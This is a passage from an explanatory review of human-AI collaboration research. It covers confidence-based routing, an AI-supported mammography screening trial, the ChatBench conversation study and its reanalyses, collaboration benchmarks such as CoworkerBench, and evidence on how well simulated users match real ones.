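AI's accuracy + share of cases sent to the person where only the person is right − share sent to the person where only the AI is right

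A router therefore has to send the person the cases that the person would get right and the AI would get wrong, while avoiding the reverse. In the insurance example, the person is right on 12 of the 34 claims on which the partners disagree. Sending the person ten of these claims, chosen at random, would on average correct about 3.5 errors and introduce about 6.5.

Researchers in the 416-rater study measured the AI's confidence in several ways, such as asking the model directly or asking it the same question five times and counting how often the answers agreed. They then tried three rules. The first followed the more confident partner, the second sent a question to people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and the third used a statistical model to predict which partner was right. They set the rules using some of the questions and tested them on others.

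Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, routing scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. The comparison favoured routing, because the researchers used whichever rule did best on the test questions in each combination.

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones too weakly. The AUC, the measure used earlier for radiologists, is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for the committees, whose confidence was measured by how far their members agreed. Calibrating the confidence scores does little to help a router identify wrong answers.

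The AI was also sometimes confidently wrong in cases where people could have helped. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on each of 39 unsafe robot tasks that the committees had judged correctly. Ties went to the AI, so even a unanimous committee could not overrule it.

Some rules relied almost entirely on one partner. The statistical model for Gemini and unassisted raters chose the AI for every question, so it missed all 418 questions on which only the committee was right. Such a rule is safe in the sense of the theorem by Peng and colleagues, but it makes the human partner redundant.

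Routing questions by subject matter did no better. The researchers gave another language model written rules about which questions suit people, based on the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, and had it assign each question before anyone answered. This method scored about one point below the AI alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The patterns of human advantage found in the earlier study apparently did not carry over to these questions.

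Combining the two helped in some cases. On factual questions, for example, the statistical model raised the combined score to 86.2%, compared with 81.2% for Sonnet and 80.4% for unassisted committees. Over all the test questions, though, the best rule for this pairing gained only about one point over Sonnet, while an oracle would have gained twelve.

### One reader or two in breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. A trial there randomised 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system helped assign cases, and the AI-supported procedure had better results (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, The Lancet, January 2026).

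*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier safety analysis, describes the AI procedure. The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologist first looked at the images without the marks. Radiologists alone decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

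The scores concentrated the cancers in a small group. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI arm, the results were:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists reading | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | 208 |

The system gave no score to the other 306. About 7% of the women had 85% of the cancers that screening found. The radiologists did 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control arm.

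The main outcome in the full trial was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds because the last screening missed them or they weren't yet detectable. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI procedure passed, but the trial doesn't show that it reduced interval cancers.

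Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear.

The Swedish system had an easier choice to make than the routers in the 416-rater study. Those routers had to decide whether to believe a person or a machine, and a wrong choice directly produced a wrong answer. The mammography system decided only how many radiologists would look, so a radiologist could still catch a cancer that the system had scored as low risk. It also didn't have to recognise its own mistakes. It had to rank women by their risk of a rare disease, and most of them plainly had low scores. (The table may exaggerate how well it ranked them, since examinations with a score of 10 got a second reader, who could find cancers that one reader would miss.)

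The participants also differed in expertise. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists in the safety analysis had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, while the raters in the other study were online workers judging unfamiliar material.

Lång and colleagues also expected the scores to influence the radiologists and tried to use that influence. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is very unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they know that the risk is high. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both arms, so the scores did not appear to cause harmful overreliance.

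The trial cannot separate the effect of assigning readers from the effect of showing scores and marks, because the AI arm included both. The AI arm improved on two unaided radiologists, with less work, but the trial cannot establish synergy because it had no AI-alone arm. All the readings took place at one Swedish centre with one AI system, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI as they grow used to it.

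## What conversation adds, and who is good at it

In most of the experiments so far, the AI's answer was fixed before the person saw it. In a conversation, the answer also depends on what the person types. The person may cause an error by leaving out half the question, or may help the system correct an error it would otherwise have missed by challenging a doubtful step.

### Turning a test into conversations

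*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured both effects with 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that AI developers widely use to report how good their models are. The questions cover elementary, high school and college mathematics, conceptual physics and moral judgement.

The researchers recruited 650 people online for the main study. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot, randomly chosen to be either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The researchers also randomly assigned people either to use the chatbot from the start or to answer each of the nine questions alone first. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents for each right answer. They had to send at least one message per question and couldn't copy and paste the text, because the researchers wanted to imitate people who have a question in their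 heads.

The two models also took the test alone, 50 times per question, in two main ways. In the single-letter version, which many public leaderboards use, the model sees a few solved examples and must reply with only a letter. In the free-text version, it gets the question and the options and can reply in any form, and another model picks out its answer.

The averages below weight the published results for each subject by its number of questions:

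| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, single letter | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| Person with AI from the start | 78% | 69% |
| Person answers first, then uses AI | 78% | 73% |

Neither AI-alone score closely predicts how well people do with the AI. Across the ten combinations of subject and model, the single-letter score differed from the joint score by 21 percentage points on average, and the free-text score by 10. The two models are 23 points apart on free text, but only 5 to 9 points apart when a person works with them.

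Predictions for single questions were worse. The correlation between free-text accuracy and joint accuracy was about 0.45, compared with the around 0.9 expected if the two had differed only by chance. Even a formula that used both person-alone and AI-alone accuracy on each question reached correlations of only 0.55 and 0.63 in the two arrangements.

### What happened in the conversations

A test score reflects real use only if the user enters the question, the AI answers it and the user accepts the answer. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations and found that only 34% followed this pattern.

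With GPT-4o, over 300 conversations failed on questions that the model always got right alone. The model gave the right answer in just 36% of them, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of these conversations, the person's first message did not closely restate the question. People often asked something related but ambiguous, such as a mathematics problem with a necessary fact missing. Most of them never received good advice, whereas the clinicians described earlier mostly went wrong by refusing it.

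Other conversations succeeded on questions that the AI alone answered correctly less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these successes (49% with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama), the AI gave the person the right answer, so something in the person's messages had probably helped it. In about a tenth, the AI first gave a wrong or unclear answer and then the right one. In the rest, the person knew the answer, worked it out or guessed. These figures cover only successful conversations, so they don't show how often a good prompt gets the right answer from a model that usually fails.

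Overall, the AI helped people who answered first. They corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones.

### Separating two abilities

These averages don't show whether some people are better than others at working with an AI. Participants answered different questions, so someone with an easy set would look skilled. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, by Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann, deals with this by applying item response theory, the statistical method behind many school and admission tests, to the ChatBench data. The November 2026 version uses 11,008 answers from 667 people.

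The method puts a person's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. The probability of a right answer depends on the difference between them:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The probability is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

Riedl and Weidmann then give each person two abilities and each question two difficulties:

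- alone: ability − difficulty = θᵢ − βⱼ
- with AI: ability − difficulty = κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ)

Here θᵢ is person i's solo ability, κᵢ is that person's collaborative ability, βⱼ is the difficulty of question j for people working alone, and γⱼ is how much that difficulty changes when an AI is available. The person's boost from the AI is κᵢ − θᵢ.

Suppose someone has a solo ability of 0 and a collaborative ability of 1. A question has a difficulty of 0.5 for a person working alone, and the AI lowers that to 0. Alone, the person's ability minus the question's difficulty is −0.5, which gives a 38% chance of a correct answer. With the AI, the difference is 1 and the chance is 73%.

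These quantities can be separated because the same people answered questions both alone and with an AI, and the same questions were used in both situations. On average, about five people answered each question alone and 15 answered it with an AI. Three solo answers per person are far too few to measure individual ability, so the model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, and does so more strongly when it has less data on that person. The results describe how abilities vary across the group but can't reliably rank individuals.

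### Who gained

People working alone got 55.5% of questions right in this sample. After adjusting for ability and difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. These gains are measured against the unaided person, so they establish only augmentation, although Riedl and Weidmann call them synergy. The size of the gains depends on the analysis. The 2025 version of *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* put them at 29 and 23 points, while the averages in the table above imply roughly 20 and 10.

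A model that gave each person separate solo and collaborative abilities predicted unseen answers clearly better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54), so people who do well alone tend to do well with an AI, but with many exceptions. Among participants with six solo answers instead of three, which measure solo ability better, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79). The two abilities still differ, but they look much more alike at this correlation, where solo ability would account for about 41% of the variation in collaborative ability, compared with 12% at 0.34.

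The people who performed worst alone gained the most, and the variance in ability was 59% smaller with an AI than without one. Part of this narrowing is due to the test, because people who already got nearly everything right could hardly improve their scores.

In a more detailed model, an extra unit of solo ability helped less than half as much with an AI as without one. The part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability helped more on questions the AI tended to get right. Good collaborators therefore seem to be people who can draw out and use the AI's knowledge. If they mainly corrected its mistakes, their advantage would have been largest on the questions it got wrong.

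Riedl and Weidmann also report that none of the 667 people had a clearly negative expected boost. This is weak evidence that the AI harmed nobody's performance, because each person gave few answers and the statistical model pulled the estimates towards a positive average. On the moral questions, people with Llama scored 72% to 74% and people alone scored 79%, although chance could explain the difference.

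### Questions the AI could not solve

Someone who copies a chatbot's answers gains nothing on questions that the chatbot gets wrong. To test for copying, Riedl and Weidmann split the questions by whether the AI alone got them right more than half the time. People improved on both sets, by 1.40 units on the questions the AI usually got right and by 0.80 (0.59 to 1.01) on the others. For a question that someone would get right half the time alone, these gains raise the chance of a correct answer to 80% and 69%, respectively. People who gained more on one set also tended to gain more on the other (correlation 0.80).

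This test splits the questions by the AI's single-letter scores, which understate what it could do in the conversations, where it had room to write out its working. GPT-4o got 49% of the high school mathematics questions right with a single letter and 85% in free text, and Llama's score on elementary mathematics rose from 43% to 88%. The AI could therefore solve many of the questions that the test counts as beyond it, so some of the gain on them may have come from copying.

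A further analysis avoids the problem by using free-text scores. In cases where the person and the AI would probably both have been wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 percentage points better (0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by following whichever partner was more accurate on the question. People whose collaborative skill was one standard deviation above average did 7.0 points better (0.2 to 13.5) than an oracle choosing between two separately produced answers.

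No one can beat that oracle just by choosing well, so this is the study's best evidence that conversation can produce right answers that neither partner would have reached alone. The evidence is still tentative, because the interval almost includes zero and the more detailed model predicted new answers only slightly better than a simpler one.

### Guessing what the AI knows

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or intends. Earlier research found that it predicts how much people contribute to human teams, and Riedl and Weidmann studied whether it also helps people work with a chatbot. They had the language model GPT-4.1 score each person's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, such as supplying a fact that the chatbot lacks, explaining how much one already knows, or asking whether an answer could be wrong.

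People with higher scores gained more accuracy from the AI (0.65 units per point, 0.02 to 1.26). The link between scores and solo accuracy was weaker and uncertain (0.40, −0.16 to 0.99). These scores also counted greetings and thanks. On a narrower scale that counted only reasoning about what the AI knew or could do, the link with gains was stronger (1.53, 0.48 to 2.57), and the link with solo accuracy was again unclear.

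The chatbot also gave better replies when people scored higher, while their solo ability made no difference to its replies. This was true between people and for the same person from one question to the next. Experience with chatbots can't easily explain the changes between one person's questions, because that experience hardly changes within a single session.

None of this shows that thinking about the AI's knowledge causes better results. The theory-of-mind scores come from the same messages that produced the replies, so a complete and specific message could earn a high score and a good reply whatever the user was thinking. GPT-4.1 assigned these scores and also rated the quality of the replies. Its theory-of-mind scores agreed only moderately with the average of several human raters, and individual human raters hardly agreed with one another. A better test would be to teach a random half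 of users to consider what the chatbot knows.

### Conversation and one-way advice

For contrast, Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the experiment by Bansal and colleagues on reviews and law school admission questions, in which people saw the AI's advice but couldn't reply to it. The last two columns show how the pairs' accuracy differed from that of people working alone, in percentage points:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Joint | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
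|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 | −10.9 |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 | −13.2 |
| Admission test | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 | −14.2 |

People did worse with the AI than without it on all 23 questions it got wrong across the three tasks. The pairs achieved synergy only because the AI was right often enough to outweigh these losses. With a less accurate AI, the same behaviour would have produced a smaller gain or none.

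The reanalysis also weakens one of the original findings. When the questions are treated as a sample from a larger set, pairs still outperform their better member on both kinds of review, but their advantage is uncertain on the admission test (4.2 points, −2.1 to 9.9), which had only 20 questions.

Riedl and Weidmann conclude that the gains on questions the AI couldn't solve come from the back-and-forth of conversation. But the AI being "wrong" means different things in the two datasets. In the advice experiment, the person saw a wrong answer. In ChatBench, the AI scored badly on the single-letter test, but it may still have given the person the right answer in the chat.

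A second reanalysis of ChatBench, by Kong and colleagues, uses the chatbot's actual recommendations. When GPT-4o recommended a wrong answer, people still answered correctly in 51 of about 135 cases (38%). With Llama, they did so in 74 of about 221 (33%). The published counts don't show how often people would have been right on those questions without the chatbot, so it is unclear whether conversation protects people from bad advice. The tasks, AI systems and participants also differed between the two experiments. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to give people the same questions and the same AI, and let only some of them talk to it.

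### Does a person with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o?

The two reanalyses reach opposite conclusions about synergy with GPT-4o. Riedl and Weidmann report that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which they score at 71%. Kong and colleagues report that GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time and people with it 85.1% (p = 0.002), and their three-region model places GPT-4o in the automation region. People with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone 78.7%, a difference too small to tell which did better.

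| | Riedl and Weidmann | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | mainly those with AI from the start | only those where the person answered first |
| Left out | none for lack of a clear AI answer | 685 of 2,884, where the AI named no definite option |
| Meaning of "AI alone" | score on the single-letter test | recommendation made in the conversation |
| GPT-4o alone | 71% | 88.4% |

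Most of the conflict comes from the score for the AI alone. The figure of 71% matches the single-letter results, but nobody in the study used GPT-4o that way. Free text is much closer to what a person would get by pasting in the question, and on free text GPT-4o scored 87%, about nine points more than people who worked with it. By that standard, there was no synergy with GPT-4o. (The ban on copying and pasting probably widened the gap, since an ordinary user could have avoided some of the incomplete prompts.)

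Llama looks better by the same standard. Pairs scored 69% to 73%, compared with 64% for Llama alone and 61% for people alone. The results varied by subject. In physics, pairs scored 67% to 73%, compared with 62% for Llama and 46% for people alone, although the lead over Llama could be due to chance. On the moral questions, pairs did no better than people alone.

Kong and colleagues left out conversations in which the AI named no definite option, which removed one of the main ways conversations failed. They also credit the AI with any help it got from the person's messages. Llama's recommendations were right 78.7% of the time in their sample, compared with 64% in free text. The excluded conversations presumably explain part of that difference, and good prompting may explain another part. Their comparison therefore covers only the last step, in which the person decides whether to accept a recommendation.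 At that step, people with GPT-4o corrected 51 wrong recommendations but gave a wrong final answer after 89 right ones.

Both papers compare plain percentages to determine which side was ahead, so their statistical models didn't cause the disagreement about that, though they do affect the explanation. Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's information 0.285 of its ideal weight (0.246 to 0.322). They measure that information by how often the AI got the same question right in about 50 separate attempts. Participants never saw this number. They saw one reply, usually with some reasoning, and had to judge it by its content. The low weight could mean that people distrusted the AI, or that they couldn't tell from one reply how dependable it was on that question.

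A simulation gives more direct evidence of distrust. When people's own answers differed from GPT-4o's recommendations, they followed GPT-4o 70% of the time. The simulation applied a rule based on the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. This meant choosing GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time, which would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that people did better than the rule with Llama because they could read its reply and spot its mistakes.

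Double-counting seems to have been a smaller problem than distrust. The preferred estimates of information overlap are 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, with the most overlap in mathematics (0.20) and none in moral judgement. But a second method gave 0.48 and 0.37, so the amount of overlap is still very uncertain.

Both models date from 2024, and neither reanalysis includes newer ones. The two papers use the same conversations, so neither replicates the other. A current model might get nearly all of these questions right alone, leaving almost no room for synergy, so a useful replication would need harder questions. It could also record whether newer models ask for information missing from a prompt, since GPT-4o often gave no clear answer in the conversations that failed.

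## Benchmarks with real and simulated users

Repeating ChatBench with a newer model requires recruiting several hundred people again. Developers avoid this when they test models alone by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules that anyone can rerun on a new system. Some researchers now want benchmarks for people and AI systems working together. Others replace the person with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, which makes each test fast and cheap.

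### Building a repeatable test

A benchmark of collaboration gives a task to an AI and a participant, who may be a person or a simulator. The designer sets what the participant knows at the start, which tools each partner has and when the session ends. Software logs every message, edit and decision. The outcome score rates the finished work. Process scores use the log to describe how the partners worked together, for example how often the participant correctly overrode the AI.

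Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a first version of a benchmark for programmers. Participants would fix real faults in public software projects under four conditions: the programmer alone, the AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. The outcome scores would be the number of faults fixed and the quality of the code. Researchers would use the log to check when programmers accepted or overrode the AI's suggestions and whether they were right to do so. Programmers would also solve other problems unaided before and after the session, to test whether they had learned anything.

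### The case for scoring teams

Kulveit and colleagues argue that developers build what benchmarks reward. Most benchmarks reward a confident answer from an AI working alone and give no credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty, adapting to the user's expertise or helping the user learn. They also fear that tests that compare AI with people steer developers towards replacing workers.

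Haupt and Brynjolfsson made a similar case on economic grounds in *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025). They call such tests "centaur evaluations", after the chess teams that combine humans and computers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest recruiting online workers, running randomised trials that vary what goes into the team, and keeping permanent leaderboards.

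In ChatBench, GPT-4o gave unclear replies to incomplete questions, a weakness that its solo test scores could not reveal. This supports the point about neglected abilities. The economic argument is more speculative because Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on theory and don't show that different benchmarks would lead companies to build different products.

To address concerns about cost, Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing: solo benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users while a design is still changing, and real participants for systems close to release.

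Another objection is that people vary, so a team's score depends on who took part. A within-subjects design reduces the problem, and so would a reliable measure of each participant's collaborative ability.

Poor repeatability is harder to fix. The questions in an ordinary benchmark stay the same, but people who take a team test in 2028 will have had more practice with AI than those who took it in 2026, so a higher score could come from the people rather than the new model. Testing an old model alongside the new one with the same recruits would separate the two effects, but it costs more and is possible only while the old model is still available.

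### Medical advice for the public

*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), a University of Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, shows that a model's score when tested alone can be far from what people achieve with its help. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

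Working alone from the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, no better than the control group, who used their usual sources. The models therefore produced neither augmentation nor synergy. The gap between the models alone and people using them was far larger than in the trials with physicians, who know which symptoms matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis.

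Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. A developer who tested only with them would have expected nearly twice the real success rate.

### A workday in a simulated company

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether an AI agent can do an office job alongside coworkers. In each of 100 tasks, the agent spends a day in a small fictional organisation with email, chat, a calendar and files. Language models play the 482 coworkers, who have their own roles and goals.

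The tasks contain 566 checks on what the agent must or must not do. In one task, a television programmer has to rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaces a local show. One check is that the agent doesn't offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. Writing the email is easy, but the agent doesn't have the authority to make the offer on its own.

Several controls make the day repeatable. Coworkers act only when the agent contacts them or the script calls on them, and the software discards any run in which a scripted event didn't happen as written. A language model grades the checks. Human reviewers agreed with its rulings 93.1% of the time and with each other 90.4% of the time.

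The agents' results still varied from run to run, so human participants are not the only source of poor repeatability. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, passed every check in at least one of three attempts on 84.0% of tasks, but in all three on only 50.0%.

Most of the benchmark tests agents alone, but a smaller study tests people working alone and with an assistant. Barres and colleagues recruited 21 American professionals in business and finance, who each did the same eight tasks, four alone and four with an assistant based on the model Astra 6. The assistant could read and send messages for them but couldn't open spreadsheets or documents.

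| | Checks met | Days with every check met |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| Person with Astra 6 assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Astra 6 alone | 70.0% | 8.6% |
| Astra 6.2 alone (highest score) | 79.1% | 54.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro alone (lowest score) | 54.0% | 0.0% |

The assistant clearly augmented participants' performance, raising their share of checks by an average of 20.2 percentage points (95% interval 13.9 to 26.5). Of the 21 participants, 19 improved.

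Whether there was synergy depends on the score. People with the assistant passed fewer checks than Astra 6 alone, but they completed a whole day without a mistake about three times as often. The second score matters more if one broken promise ruins the day. However, the evidence for this advantage is thin because the figure for Astra 6 alone comes from at most 24 runs, and the researchers chose these eight tasks partly because models tended to fail them.

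The advantage disappeared in a second study, in which 33 other people used the same assistant for tasks from a set of 28. They met every check on 19.8% of days, compared with 46.5% for Astra 6 alone. Many of these tasks relied on files that the assistant couldn't open.

The conditions also favoured the models. The clock for people ran eight times faster than real time, so they had at most an hour to complete a working day. Each of an agent's turns took 30 simulated seconds, no matter how much it read. The human scores are therefore a lower limit on what these professionals could do in their own jobs.

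The models' lead was smallest on checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. Across both studies, people met 56% of these checks, most of them with the assistant's help, and the average agent met 57%. On technical checks, people met 69% and the average agent met 95%. A person could still improve an agent's discretion if the two made different mistakes, but the published results don't show how much their mistakes overlapped.

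### How user simulators work

The simplest user simulator is an ordinary language model instructed to behave like a customer with a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. It exchanges messages with the assistant until it signals that it has finished or reaches a limit. Many designers also have it rate the assistant afterwards, as in a customer survey.

Designers can make the role-play more varied by adding a personality trait, such as impatience, or by starting with a real user's message. Alternatively, they can fine-tune the model (train it further) on messages that real people sent to chatbots. The model then learns to write what users tend to write, whereas an ordinary chatbot has learned to write helpful replies.

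Researchers check user simulators in several ways, and a simulator can pass one check and fail another. They compare a simulator's behaviour and ratings with those of people, ask a classifier or human readers to tell simulated users from real ones, and see whether the simulator ranks AI systems in the same order as human judges. The most demanding check is to develop an assistant using the simulator and then test the assistant with real users.

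### How closely simulators match people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with 451 people. They role-played airline or shop customers in 165 tasks, using the same AI agent as the 31 simulators they were compared with.

The researchers summarise the match in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It is the plain average of six scores:

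- four for behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to problems
- one for outcomes: how close the agent's success rate with the simulator is to its success rate with people, on tasks of similar difficulty
- one for ratings: how close the simulator's survey answers are to people's

For each feature of behaviour, such as the share of polite messages, the score is:

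match = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of the two values)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, a match of about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, a match of about 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another. Simulators tended to be wordy and polite, to give all the details at once, and to change approach quietly where a real customer would complain. Most general-purpose simulators therefore made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators also rated the quality of the interaction too generously. GPT-5.1, for instance, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale.

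A single index can hide large differences between its parts. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, but its outcome error was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people, so a model can evidently produce realistic success rates without sounding like a user. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the outcome error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

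Simulated users can also match real users on average without matching their range of behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user behaved, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

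For coding, the divergence was 0.028 between two sets of real users and 0.246 for the closest simulator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For writing, it was 0.020 between real users and at least 0.41 for every simulator. Gemini reproduced some of the substance of coding conversations, such as rejecting a solution or asking for another. It did not reproduce the terse, businesslike users and instead generated enthusiastic ones who said hello, goodbye and thank you too often. Larger models were not consistently closer to real users, so newer models alone may not solve the problem.

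Mixing simulators helped a little when they behaved differently from each other. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro for some coding conversations and GPT-5.4 for others lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing two similar simulators didn't help.

### When realism changes the result

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested whether a more realistic user simulator gives a more accurate evaluation of search systems. Its prompted simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier could tell the simulator's messages from real ones with an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 would be guessing. Better prompts hardly lowered the AUC, but fine-tuning reduced it to 0.45.

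The difference mattered most where the search system was failing. In one set of tests, real users' queries found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those same turns, the prompted simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned simulator's did so 14% of the time. An evaluator using the prompted simulator would have missed most of the failures. Telling the simulator to be brief reduced the error but didn't remove it, because its queries still differed from people's in content.

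When three readers tried to tell the fine-tuned simulator from a real user, they identified the human correctly in only 4 to 11 of 30 trials, fewer than the 15 or so expected from guessing. They seem to have found the simulator more convincing than the real people, so some difference remained, although Zerhoudi and colleagues say that even human readers couldn't tell the two apart.

The simulator also ranked 12 search systems in much the same order as expert judges did. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.66 on one year's test set and 0.91 on two others. The ranking stayed about as accurate when the researchers removed the simulated user's personality, because it depended on the model's ability to judge whether a passage was relevant. A simulator can therefore rank systems well without behaving like a user. The simulator's rankings were less reliable when systems were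 similar. Among the six most similar systems in the first test set, the correlation fell to 0.33, which could be due to chance.

### Training an assistant on simulated users

Developers also use simulators to train assistants, which gives a direct test of the simulators' value. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to act as a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages.

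The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
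| Trained on fine-tuned simulator, against trained on role-play | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

("Untrained" here means the original assistant, before any practice with simulated users.)

Training the assistant with the role-playing simulator raised its score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but made no detectable difference for people. A developer who tested the assistant only with that simulator would have reported a large improvement. In a separate automated test, using a larger simulator produced a better assistant when the simulator was fine-tuned, but gave no clear gain when it was role-playing.

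The result comes from writing tasks and a small model, and the study measured which reply people preferred, not whether their finished text was better. It is still the strongest evidence here that fine-tuned simulators are useful, because Suh and colleagues tested the assistants on people who had no part in the training.

### What simulators can replace

These results support using simulators to find obvious faults, try out many versions of a design, and rank systems that differ clearly in quality. They also support training systems on simulators fine-tuned on real messages, provided people test the resulting system. Success rates and satisfaction scores from simulators are poor estimates of what real users would achieve or feel.

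As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest running every task with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each subject. Researchers would then report whether the ranking of the systems stayed the same. Agreement among several simulators is a weaker check, because most of them make similar errors.

Studies with simulated users cannot establish synergy between people and AI, because the person-alone score has to come from people, and a simulated user may lack the knowledge a real user needs to correct the AI. This limits even well-designed studies of how teams should organise their work.

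### Measuring the process

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) uses interaction logs to study why adding a collaborator can make a team worse. Teams analysed data files to answer 38 archaeology questions, such as which century copper use first peaked in. Each team had one AI agent and up to two simulated humans, all run by the same language model. One simulated human was told to focus on data analysis and the other on interpretation.

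The researchers measured how evenly team members took the initiative:

initiative = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here n is the number of team members and pᵢ is member i's share of the moves that steered the work. An even split gives 1, and a 90–10 split in a team of two gives 0.47. Another measure, hypothesis support, is a different language model's judgment of how well the evidence in the log backed the submitted answer.

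The teams were organised in different ways across 1,482 sessions. Some teams first agreed on a shared record of who knew what and who would check what. Some had approval steps, in which a particular member had to accept an action before it took effect.

| Team | Initiative | Hypothesis support | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | – | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Agent and two simulated humans | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
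| The same, with shared record | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| The same, with approval steps | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| The same, with both | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

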